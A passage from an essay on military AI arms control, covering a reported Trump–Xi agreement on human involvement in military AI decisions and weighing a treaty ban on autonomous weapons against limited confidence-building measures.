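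Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that same week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, so the claim rests on Bessent's account. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

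Bessent has given different accounts of which military decisions need a human. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a patrol boat returning fire. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human. Under the later two versions, two swarms could still exchange fire by themselves, because neither government would regard a single shot as a major operation. Requiring human involvement is also a weak safeguard, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a strike would still count as involved.

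### Ban them or manage them?

Altmann and Sauer want a binding treaty that prohibits the military use of weapons that make life-and-death decisions without human control, but not the underlying technology. Their precedent is the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, which protects soldiers' eyes without affecting lasers in range-finders or hospitals. They argue that only a ban would deal with all the legal, ethical and strategic objections to such weapons.

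They find the alternatives worse. Any government could easily break a moratorium, because so much of the technology is civilian. A voluntary code based on humanitarian law would not reduce the risk of escalation. An agreement among the leading powers to limit encounters between swarms would address that risk, but not the objection that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

Supporters of limited measures doubt that a ban is achievable, partly because inspectors can't measure software the way they measured missiles. Methods for examining the inside of an AI model aren't yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The technology also changes faster than diplomats negotiate, and private companies develop most of it. The paper concludes that this may not be the time for arms control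 on AI, and describes confidence-building measures as another way to reduce the risk. Conditions for arms control in general are also poor, with New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, having expired in February 2026.

The comparison with blinding lasers is weaker than Altmann and Sauer suggest. Doctors can often recognise a laser injury, but an autonomous attack may leave the same wreckage as a remotely controlled one, as the investigators in Zaporizhzhia found. Blinding lasers were also of modest military value, so governments gave up little by banning them. In 2017 Altmann and Sauer could still argue that no country had a clear lead in autonomous weapons and that there was time to agree on limits. By late 2026 Russia and Ukraine had apparently both used weapons that a treaty banning autonomous weapons would forbid.

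There is still a case for a ban. Even an imperfect one could make these weapons embarrassing to use and harder to sell, and glass boxes would give investigators records to request. Limited measures such as hotlines cannot help people killed in the first minute, and governments may adopt the easiest measures and then claim to have solved the problem.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely the main military powers are to accept each option. Suppose a ban would remove 80 per cent of the risk of unintended escalation but has a 10 per cent chance of success, while limited measures would remove 20 per cent and have a 50 per cent chance. The expected reduction is 8 per cent for the ban and 10 per cent for the limited measures. If the ban's chance of success were 15 per cent, its expected reduction would be 12 per cent, making it the better choice. Nobody knows the real figures well enough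 to be confident about which side is right.

The options are also compatible unless work on one prevents the other. According to the same paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed in 2024 combining a ban on using autonomous weapons independently of people with agreed levels of autonomy and more openness about what armed forces have deployed. Such a treaty would probably have to exempt missile defences, which often have to fire before a person can decide, so distance rules and limits on returning fire would still be necessary after a ban.
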